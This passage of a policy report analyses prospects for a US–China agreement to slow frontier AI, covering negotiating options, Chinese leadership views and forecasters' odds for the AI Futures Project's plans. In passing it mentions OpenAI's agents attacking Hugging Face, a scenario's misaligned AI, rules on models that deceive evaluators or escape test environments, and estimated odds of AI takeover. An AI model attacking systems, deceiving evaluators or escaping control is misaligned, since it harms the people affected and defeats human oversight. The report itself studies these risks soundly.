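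Sabotage also conflicts with good security. MIRI notes that the threat of sabotage works only if AI projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and attack them. If the US government used Plan C to improve its companies' security, their projects would be harder to sabotage. That would be good for the United States, but it would take away one of China's reasons to feel safe without a treaty.

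### A negotiated agreement

Of these choices, only an agreement would slow China with its consent, so the United States wouldn't have to keep using up its lead. That depends on Beijing accepting limits and inspections and continuing to comply. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) reports official pushback in China, but finds that the country's technology and policy communities are sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it outright.

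Negotiators could begin with agreements that don't limit speed. Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on. A speed limit on AI that improves itself, the only pacing agreement of the three, would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

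Two China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, propose something more modest. One of them, Sheehan (2026), writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now. He wants each government to make AI safer for its own reasons while they exchange testing methods and learn how seriously the other takes the risks. For example, he would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He concedes that this approach might not be enough.

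Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, considers a grand bargain to end AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He and Sheehan both oppose trading chips for safety. Singer says the 2024 Geneva talks went badly partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.

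Sheehan's reason is that safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed. This is convincing for safety research, which depends on people trying hard. It is less convincing for pacing, because a limit on compute can work even if a government accepts it reluctantly, as long as inspectors can check it. A president who wanted a pacing agreement would probably have to offer Beijing something, and easier access to chips is the concession it has asked for. But more chips would help China race if the deal collapsed, so any relief would have to be easy to reverse.

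### What would push Washington towards talks?

A shrinking lead could make a deal more attractive to the United States. In the game from the section on restraint, mutual pacing was worth 60 to each country. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race that carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing would be worth 71 to it, so it would refuse to pace. If its chance of winning fell to 60%, racing would be worth only 52, and the deal would be better.

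The calculation assumes that each country can catch the other cheating, and it leaves out the option of holding China back. In 2026, after K3 made the American lead look very small, the Trump administration agreed to a regular AI dialogue with China and later tried to hold China back by tightening the chip rules. This is weak evidence of what an administration that wanted control would do, because Trump didn't want to slow down.

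A serious incident would make control more urgent, but its effect on negotiations would depend on the cause. If an American model caused the damage, the obvious response would be stricter rules at home. If a Chinese model did, Congress might demand sanctions. The incident most likely to lead to talks would be one that neither government could prevent alone, such as criminals in a third country using freely available models from both countries. Singer argues for talks on this kind of misuse because a model developed in one country can cause catastrophic harm in any other.

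If China kept advancing during an American slowdown and it became clear that the United States was losing its lead by slowing down alone, Washington could either seek an agreement or return to racing. The AI Futures Project explicitly keeps the second option open. Negotiation would be easier if the United States already had auditors and tested rules that it could offer to extend to China. An administration that had relied on a few voluntary promises would have little to offer.

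### Domestic rules first, or China first?

Some China hawks, who favour a tough policy towards Beijing, say that Washington can't restrain its own companies until it is sure China will do the same. This argument is serious because a country that paces while its rival races ahead gets the worst of the possible outcomes. It may also lose its leverage. If American companies had already slowed down, Beijing could benefit without giving anything in return.

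Kokotajlo thinks serious domestic regulation should usually come before a deal with China. He told Lawfare that he may regret how the group set up *AI 2040*, in which Congress passes a modest transparency law but nothing important happens until the two countries reach a deal. Many Americans want serious regulation regardless of what China does, so it may be easier to achieve. He also thinks China is more likely to join a system that the United States has already started to apply to itself.

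AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly argues that if the United States slowed down during a period of intense instability caused by powerful AI, and offered to let each country audit the other, China would have a strong incentive to agree. Without audits, Beijing couldn't tell a real slowdown from a public relations exercise.

The Biological Weapons Convention partly supports both views, because the Soviet Union signed it after Nixon had gone first, and then cheated. Going first may therefore help persuade a rival to sign an agreement without ensuring that it complies.

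The United States could reduce this risk by making its restraint conditional. The AI Futures Project suggests tightening the American limits if China adopts similar ones and relaxing them if China speeds up. This would preserve some leverage, though Beijing would have to believe that Washington could do both. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that limits begin only if companies automate specified parts of AI research and this creates serious risks. Such a rule would have few downsides if those risks never appeared, so people who disagree about how soon they will appear could support it.

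For a slowdown of a few months, Kokotajlo's order seems better. The United States could give up some of its lead, and a working system at home would give negotiators something specific to discuss. The hawks' argument gets stronger as the slowdown gets longer, and a halt of several years would be very hard to defend without China. But if each government waits for the other, that could mean that nobody does the preparatory work. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, warns that key groups may not engage with pacing until Washington or Beijing treats it as a priority, or at least a possibility.

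The way people talk about China could also affect the choice. According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the AI Futures Project inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race. Ngo would challenge the premise more directly and say there is no race to win, because the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo said that Ngo may be right, but that the group wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believe.

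Ngo's objection has some force because senior officials read the group's work. Vice President JD Vance read its first scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios. An official who already thinks in terms of a race may remember the warning that China is close behind and forget the proposed solution. But an official who is worried about China might stop reading a proposal that denied there was any competition. A survey experiment could help settle this by giving congressional staff the same proposal with and without race language, then asking what they would support.

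### What a president could do alone

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation, though some measures, such as creating an agency with the power to compel audits, may need approval from Congress. Friedman emphasizes the limits on a president's control. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts can block orders that violate property rights or the Constitution. State governments also have a say over energy and construction.

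A president can tighten chip exports under existing law, as the Commerce Department did in November, but telling American companies how to divide their compute would be much more open to legal challenge. A government that wanted control quickly might therefore begin by restraining China, even if domestic rules would do more for safety.

Presidents can make international agreements in several ways. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so neither party is likely to be able to approve one alone. Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both chambers, as it did with SALT I in 1972. A president can also act on existing authority or make a political commitment with no legal force, such as the Iran nuclear deal.

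A president might not be free to choose the quickest of these. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States takes on an obligation to limit its armed forces or armaments. It isn't clear whether a limit on commercial AI would count, but a limit that covered military AI probably would. A dialogue or a hotline wouldn't raise this problem, which is one reason they are easier to agree to.

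Beijing might prefer a treaty because it would show that both Republicans and Democrats supported the deal. But Senate consent doesn't stop a president from withdrawing. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, although the Senate had approved both. A law that gave companies clear duties might last longer, because a president can't repeal it alone.

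China hawks could also change the terms of a deal without defeating it. When Congress approved SALT I, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not leave the United States with inferior forces. Hawks today might similarly demand that an AI agreement preserve the American lead, the condition Beijing would find hardest to accept. They would probably also object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

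Industry could help or obstruct an agreement. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for some limits, but investors expect these companies to grow quickly. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to declare their models safe. A rule that reserves compute for customers might meet less resistance than a halt to new data centres, because the companies could keep selling their existing models.

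Many American politicians also distrust international regulation. Trump, for example, has attacked "globalist" rules. They would object less if each government regulated its own companies, but they would still object, because checks on American companies would do little to reassure China if only Americans carried them out.

### Does Plan A assume the politics it needs?

Friedman's main criticism is that *AI 2040* claims to test a policy but assumes the political change on which the policy depends. In the story, an alarmed president quickly directs private companies, reorganises their compute and commits the country to a decade of inspections. Friedman argues that winning an election doesn't give a president the staff or legal powers to do this. He also thinks Plan A assumes that Washington can command industry as Beijing does, and that Beijing will become as open to auditors as American institutions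 are.

He also argues that the United States and China could both fear AI and still disagree about how to divide its benefits. Plan A offers China access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. But Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as an attempt to contain China. Better inspections can't help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both governments.

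Kokotajlo partly answered this when he told Lawfare that the story "assumes the government does what we recommend" and is deliberately a bit optimistic. It is meant to test whether the plan would work if a government tried it, since many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable once somebody describes the steps in detail. This is a reasonable defence of the method. A story can reveal, for example, that a treaty would leave behind a dangerous stock of chips, even if nobody is likely to sign the treaty.

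But it doesn't answer the argument about bargaining, because the authors wrote the American president's acceptance into the story.

Friedman may still overstate how fixed the bargaining problem is. In the earlier example, a United States with an 80% chance of winning would prefer mutual pacing once it put the risk of catastrophe above about 11%, even though the deal gave both countries the same result. Real governments don't calculate so neatly, but greater fear can make them accept a division they would otherwise reject. The case for expecting a deal therefore requires a president who is much more worried about AI than Trump is, but not one who is also indifferent to American power.

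Friedman would work up to Plan A gradually, through narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either country could reverse. He also wants American laws that could survive a change of president. Kokotajlo prefers to start with domestic rules, which brings him somewhat closer to Friedman's view.

Kokotajlo would like policymakers to use war games as well as written scenarios, so that somebody has the job of breaking the plan. He gives the example of a Japanese rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans had his fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. His colleagues dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know about the attack, and then lost the real battle in much the same way. A similar exercise for Plan A would need people to play the Senate, the courts and the AI companies as well as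 Beijing.

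## Would China's leaders accept a limit on AI development?

China's leaders would probably refuse any limit on AI that kept their country in second place. They might accept one that let China catch up, because a trailing country gains a great deal when the country ahead slows down. Both judgements rest on public statements, since outsiders know almost nothing about what Xi Jinping and his colleagues say about frontier AI in private.

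The Chinese Communist Party can already order Chinese companies to slow down, so a wish to control AI wouldn't by itself lead it to negotiate. It needs an agreement only to affect what American companies do. Its interest in one therefore depends on how much it fears an American AI accident or the United States winning the AI race.

### Which sources show the leadership's views?

The best public evidence is Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Xi said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". But he proposed no limit on development, which he wanted to proceed "with both speed and stability". He put innovation and growth first among his four recommendations and safety second.

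Official plans are also good evidence of policy, though officials write them for particular audiences. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of a plan released at the same conference a year earlier, opens by describing AI as a driving force for industrial change and an "international public good".

Party newspapers print what the Party wants readers to hear, which may differ from what its negotiators would accept. Statements by scientists and government advisers reveal even less about the leadership. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* covered a Hong Kong conference. Despite the headline, the speakers were senior scientists and policy experts, who may advise the government but don't set its policy.

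Public debate in China is a poor guide to private opinion, because criticism can be risky. Lawfare describes state media attacks on a critic of state surveillance and argues that such reprisals have made criticism rare. But Chinese experts have publicly argued both for and against slowing AI, which suggests that the leadership hasn't imposed a single position.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's fullest remarks on AI used to come in closed Politburo sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries. None of the public sources shows how he would weigh a slowdown against growth or rivalry with the United States.

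### What the weaker side gains from a limit

In the earlier game, mutual pacing was worth 60 to each country. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race that carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the race was worth 71 to the United States but only 14 to China. On these numbers, China should want a pacing deal, but the United States would refuse it.

Its answer may change if the deal preserves the American lead. Suppose such a deal is worth only 25 to China.

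| China's estimate of its chance of winning | Value of racing to China | Deal between equals (60) | Deal that keeps the US ahead (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Accept | Accept |
| 40% | 33 | Accept | Refuse |
| 70% | 61.5 | Refuse | Refuse |

China would refuse the unequal deal if it thought its chance of winning was above about 32%, and the equal deal if it thought its chance was above about 68%. Chinese confidence therefore matters as much as the real gap. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators think Washington sought talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. An official who believed this would see little reason to freeze the competition now. A shrinking gap may therefore make Beijing less willing to negotiate, even as it makes Washington more willing.

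The calculation also assumes that the winner takes everything, which Chinese leaders may not believe. Some American technologists think the first self-improving AI would bring an enormous strategic advantage. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) contrasts them with Chinese experts, who tend to see AI as a source of growth, more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon. The Cairo Review essay on the AI race supposes that officials in Beijing know the American argument about a decisive advantage but probably haven't thought through what it implies.

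If so, China's leaders may not yet feel their strongest reason to sign. If they came to feel it, they could also respond with force. The same essay warns that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island in ways it wouldn't otherwise consider.

### How worried is the Party about losing control?

Chinese policy has long required AI to be "controllable", but Arcesati explains that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In July, Xi used a more specific phrase, "loss of control". This was his first known use of it about AI, though he had used it in January about future technologies in general.

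Arcesati still isn't sure that China's leaders share the worries of Western safety researchers. The day before Xi's speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that treated human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. A leader with that concern might restrict the use of AI in courts or schools without slowing the development of better models.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a small but meaningful change in how Chinese leaders talk about AI safety. They used to mention it near the end of their remarks, if at all, and regarded the dangers of the most capable models as distant. Xi gave safety more attention as Chinese models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic, because China also wants to look responsible to the countries where it hopes to spread its AI.

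Two American specialists disagree more sharply. Ryan Fedasiuk told The Economist that China's stated concerns are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Singer, one of the Carnegie specialists who favour narrow talks, thinks recognition of extreme risks is "no longer one-sided". He points to Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

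Both could be right, because Fedasiuk is judging official statements while Singer's best evidence comes from researchers. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) includes figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers had reported any safety test results alongside a release in the past year, according to the same group.

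Chinese rules have the same weakness. A national standards committee has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework that covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that this framework is only guidance. The binding rules apply mainly when a company offers AI to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, which a pacing agreement would have to cover. Beijing is preparing a general AI law, and making the framework's provisions binding in that law would be much better evidence of concern than further speeches.

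Some Chinese scientists have gone further than the government. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Werbach describes as meetings of leading scientists from both countries, produced a joint statement in Beijing. Its signatories, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In April 2026, the government adviser Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI, according to The Economist. Chinese diplomats have also raised the idea of a pause.

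Others oppose a general slowdown. At the December conference, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and markets, and suspected that the powerful people calling for restraint had vested interests. But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These restrictions would be narrower than Amodei's proposed speed limit, though both address AI that changes itself. Chinese experts who reject a general slowdown might therefore support an agreement limited to self-improving AI.

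### The fear of permanent second place

Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has more advanced technology. The article links this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, when stronger foreign powers made China open its ports, give up territory and pay compensation. That history has made officials wary of any deal that might slow China's development or keep it a second-tier power.

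Zhao had made a related point about nuclear weapons in *View From Beijing* (Zhao, 2020), arguing that effective arms control with China would probably require confidence-building measures by the United States. That year China refused to join nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow. A senior Chinese diplomat said China would be happy to take part if the Americans cut their arsenal to its level. Beijing therefore objected to limits that would leave the two countries unequal.

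In 1996, China agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons even though it was far behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. However, China had just finished a last series of tests, and being behind may matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. Plan A would address this objection by holding both countries to the same ceiling. A treaty that cut both countries' research compute by the same percentage would not, because the United States would keep its advantage in chips.

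### Is safety a pretext for containment?

Chinese state media present American calls for a slowdown as a way to protect the American lead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who say that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accuses American AI companies of trying to keep their market dominance. People’s Daily Online (2026) complained in June that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry. The Korea Times reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment.

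The suspicion has some basis. Qian quotes Amodei's view that pacing requires democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that Washington would ask China to slow down and stay behind. American policy gives the same impression. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that in mid-November, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration doesn't mention China, but Washington released its new chip rule on the same day.

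Some people in China also fear that sharing safety data would give away technical secrets, and one former American official's view of the talks would worry them. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, says that dialogue helps Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

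Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thinks safety data is hard to separate from information that helps developers. Both countries could reduce the risk of helping each other's developers by agreeing on common tests and keeping the results private. That might work for a safety guardrail, but a pacing agreement would need each country to show the other that it was complying.

It is hard to tell how much of this suspicion is sincere. Complaints about containment help Beijing argue for looser chip controls, so it has a reason to make them even if it believes some of the American warnings. The complaints may make a deal slightly harder to explain at home, but the Party controls the newspapers that print them and could change the message.

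### How much growth would Beijing have to give up?

Xi called AI a "new engine of world economic growth" and said the core industries of China's "smart economy" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. His government has a programme, AI Plus, to spread the technology through the economy. Werbach quotes its description of AI as "a powerful engine of economic development".

Much of this growth would come from using AI in factories, robots and services, which weakens the economic argument against a limit. A rule that reserved most compute for serving customers would still allow this, and might suit China better than the United States. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, told DW that Chinese companies may already be adopting AI faster than American ones.

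A capability ceiling could still reduce China's influence abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on its technology. Inspectors can't control a model once anyone can download it, so an agreement might have to restrict the release of the most capable ones. But in July, Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI. DW also reports that people in China fear AI less than Americans do, so Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow down.

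### Would China sign and then cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue that Beijing strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They think American law would make American companies obey a treaty, and that China would take advantage of this. Their argument is hard to reconcile with Zhao's account, because if Chinese strategists distrust agreements with stronger countries, Beijing should be reluctant to sign one.

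China's behaviour so far fits Zhao's account better. At the Geneva talks in 2024, its officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, according to The Economist. A government that saw arms control as an easy way to trap its rival would have been keener to start. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that Beijing was holding out for better terms. They are also right that courts, journalists and whistleblowers would make cheating harder in the United States. That is a good reason for strict inspections, but it is little evidence of what Beijing intends.

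In 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms then saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but by 2018 a senior American intelligence official was accusing China of breaking the agreement. An AI deal that was equally hard to check might also restrain China somewhat at first, then stop doing so as relations worsened.

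American negotiators would also remember distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In September, three US security agencies said that Chinese developers had used it to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026). Beijing disputed the claims. Even if true, they would be weak evidence that China would break a treaty, because no agreement between the two governments prohibited distillation. But senators would probably cite them against any deal.

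China could also sign mainly to slow the United States, and still comply. This would be an ordinary motive, since each country would want the agreement to restrain the other. The danger for Washington is a limit that barely restricts China. If the ceiling were set just above the best Chinese model, for example, American companies would have to stop at once while Chinese companies could continue for months.

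Both a sincere Chinese government and a cynical one would sign that deal, so Washington could not infer China's intentions from its signature. Washington could learn more by asking for inspections of large Chinese data centres before the American limits took effect. A cynical government would be less likely to agree, although a sincere one might also refuse for fear of spying.

### What would Beijing want in return?

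Beijing's clearest request is for looser export controls, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post that draws on reports by Nikkei and Reuters. Beijing has also asked for access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Washington can grant some of this under existing law. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule that opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip with a 25% tariff. By May the administration had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But Beijing told its companies to pause their orders and steered them towards Chinese chips. Beijing may therefore want the means to make good chips more than it wants American chips, which would also explain the request for memory.

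Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* notes that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. The closer they come to succeeding, the less Washington can get in exchange for access to American chips.

A large sale would also be hard to reverse. If the ten companies had bought all the H200s they were allowed, China would have gained about 750,000 chips, each at least as powerful as an H100. That is more computing power than the secret project has in *AI 2040*. Washington could instead rent computing power in data centres abroad to Chinese companies, and cut off their access if China broke the agreement.

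Beijing would immediately see that Washington could withdraw a concession on chips, and the easier that is to do, the less the concession is worth to Beijing. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes American chip policy as "selective, conditional approval", intended to keep the Chinese market without giving China a stable source of advanced computing power. The administration was also tightening its restrictions at the end of 2026. Its November rule targeted rented chips, and after Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

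Salib also argues that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI, to encourage a mutual deal. The Korea Times column argues instead that safety talks must stay separate from the economic contest because existential risks shouldn't become bargaining chips.

Keeping chip controls separate seems right for talks about testing and accidents, which both countries can hold without giving anything up. That would be much harder in talks about pacing, because chips determine how fast each country can go. But Salib's threat would work only if Beijing believed the pressure would stop once it agreed. Washington could make that more believable by listing the controls it would lift and removing them one at a time as inspectors confirmed China was complying.

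China might also value equal status. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, describes the two countries as "two major AI powers" that should work together on governance. In his July speech, Xi objected to "placing one country's security over that of others". An agreement that gave both countries the same ceiling, the same inspections and an equal say over changes would address that objection without sending China any chips. But the United States would have to stop insisting on a permanent lead, a position both Trump and Bessent have publicly defended.

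## How well did forecasters anticipate the change?

Hardly anyone published a forecast about AI policy that the events of 2026 could have proved wrong. The year's changes of opinion clearly surprised some well-informed people, but with so few published forecasts, it is difficult to show that opinion changed faster than forecasters expected. The most useful record is Daniel Kokotajlo's. His reported odds of an American race fell sharply over the summer, while his odds of a deal with China rose only a little.

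A forecast can be tested only if it has a probability, a deadline and a description clear enough for people who disagree to settle whether the event happened. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is unlikely. A story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about a 33% chance of coming true in full.

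### Would the US government take over?

Several of the older forecasts concern a government takeover of frontier AI. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In 2025 volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus put the probability that a "government project" would develop "transformative AI" at 13%.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a more careful attempt, a three-hour workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants studied past cases, gave estimates and revised them after discussion, without having to reach a consensus. The question was whether the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that makes research on better algorithms ten times faster, assuming an American project developed that system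 by 2035. This counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and received the finished model to use as it chose.

On average, the participants put the probability of this at 34%. They were very uncertain, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the professional forecasters 28%, but with so few people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of companies, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor, at 9%. They gave only 4% to nationalising a company partway through the work and 3% to compelling one by law.

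A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thinks a government takeover of AI companies is much more likely than this. The reader argues that a takeover would be the simplest promise for candidates competing to sound tough on these unpopular companies, and that the United States, which once banned alcohol, is capable of drastic measures. So far the White House has instead asked the companies to regulate themselves.

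The organisers had given participants a list of 35 earlier American innovations. The US government had led 23% of the AI developments on the list, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the technologies with military and civilian uses, and 78% of the megaprojects. A forecaster who starts from a historical rate must first decide which category AI most resembles, and that choice alone can change the forecast by more than 50 percentage points. Discussion didn't help much either, because participants' final estimates stayed very close to their first ones.

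The workshop was about control and provides very little evidence about negotiation. The definition was also strict. A law that let the president stop a dangerous training run would not have counted, so the answer could still be no even if Washington regulated frontier AI heavily.

### The odds for each plan

Five of the AI Futures Project's six authors estimated the odds of a deal with China, and they split Plan C into two versions. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, gives the odds shown on the scenario's website on 4 October.

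| Plan | What would count | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown with open research | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month, without regulation | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25–50% |

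All five thought Plan D, the race, was the most likely. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean each at 30%, Ryan Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%. Wishful thinking doesn't seem to have affected these numbers much. Lifland, for example, thought Plan D was the most likely even though he estimates that the world would have only a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under it, compared with 72% under Plan A.

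In late July, 80,000 Hours gave the authors' odds as 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The two ranges are compatible, because a looser description should get a higher number. Both leave out some pacing agreements. A treaty that capped research compute but let companies keep their methods secret would fall short of Plan A, which requires open research, and the authors count a negotiated halt under "other". The chance that the two countries agree to some limit on speed must therefore be higher than the chance of Plan A, though nobody has said by how much.

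Even under these definitions, it is debatable whether Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks counts as Plan C. The delay is longer than the month that the plan requires, but the plan is meant to describe what happens when AI is about to take over AI research.

We won't learn much from the outcome about who forecast best. Suppose one forecaster gives Plan A a 3% chance and another gives it 15%. If the deal happens, the second will have given it five times the probability the first did, which is fairly strong evidence of better judgement. If it doesn't happen, which both expect, the first looks better by a factor of only 97/85, or about 1.14. We would need many similar cases to tell which forecaster is better, but we will have only one.

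### How far did Kokotajlo change his mind?

Lawfare recorded its interview with Kokotajlo on 3 August, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The host, Kevin Frazier, said that since the incident Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo answered the rest of the question and didn't dispute the figures.

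Comparing these two changes in odds shows how strong the new evidence must have seemed to him. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

- For Plan A, the odds rose from 15/85 to 18/82, or from 0.176 to 0.220. They are about 1.24 times what they were.
- For Plan D, the odds fell from 30/70 to 20/80, or from 0.429 to 0.250. They are about 0.58 times what they were.

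The change for Plan D is about two and a half times as large as the change for Plan A on a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving count as equal steps.

Even the small rise for Plan A may not reflect new confidence in a deal. The ten points that Plan D lost had to go to the other possibilities. If Kokotajlo had shared them out in proportion, Plan A would have risen from 15% to about 17%. Before the incident, he gave Plan A a 21% chance if the United States didn't race (15/70). Afterwards he gave it 22.5% (18/80), which is hardly a change when the figures are this round.

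So Kokotajlo became much more confident that the United States would restrain AI somehow, but barely more confident that it would do so with China.

Kokotajlo's remarks in the interview fit this reading. He called the AI employees' July letter "really encouraging" because they were in effect asking for something other than Plan D, which he said was more or less what the companies had been planning. The letter had come out six days earlier, so it may have contributed to the revision along with the attack.

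The revised figures warrant some caution because they rest on what the host said. According to Hamamoto, the scenario's website still gave Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan D as 30% on 4 October, although the authors had corrected other parts of the site as late as 23 September. As of 2 October, no post on the AI Futures Project's blog had a title announcing new odds for the plans. The group publishes a graph of how Kokotajlo's estimates for the arrival of advanced AI have changed since 2020. A similar graph for the plans would show whether Amodei's September essay, the White House accord or the midterms changed his estimates further.

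### What AI 2027 predicted about politics

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, makes many political predictions but gives no separate probability for each. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026, but this could hardly test the political ones, because the chapters for 2025 are mostly about unreliable AI agents and very large data centres. In August, according to Hamamoto, the group estimated that AI progress was moving at about 70–90% of the speed in the scenario, but this estimate does not assess the political predictions.

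Most of the political events come later in the story. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. This prediction is precise enough to check when the year ends. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that the leading company's AI is misaligned. Foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee to oversee the company. By then, according to the workshop report's summary, the US government has a close partnership with the company and controls its main decisions about training and release.

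Loud calls for a slowdown came about a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, and many came from inside the companies. *AI 2027* was right that evidence of misaligned AI could cause political alarm, but it didn't anticipate that the heads of the leading companies would be among those raising the alarm. The accord is voluntary for now, though the government control described in the scenario could still happen in 2027.

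Alexander also credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing something like this year's fight over Fable, one of Anthropic's models. He may be right, but a scenario of about 50 pages contains many details, and people remember the ones that resemble the news. A fair assessment would list every political prediction in advance and count the misses too.

### Did opinion move faster than forecasters expected?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people have been very wrong about how fast the range of acceptable policies shifts. Listing the forecasts with the dates when they could be resolved helps test this claim.

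| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Probability | When it could be settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | "Some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 | None given | End of 2028 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Washington controls the leading company's main decisions by 2027 | None given | End of 2027 |
| 2025 | Metaculus | A "government project" develops "transformative AI" | 13% | When such AI exists |
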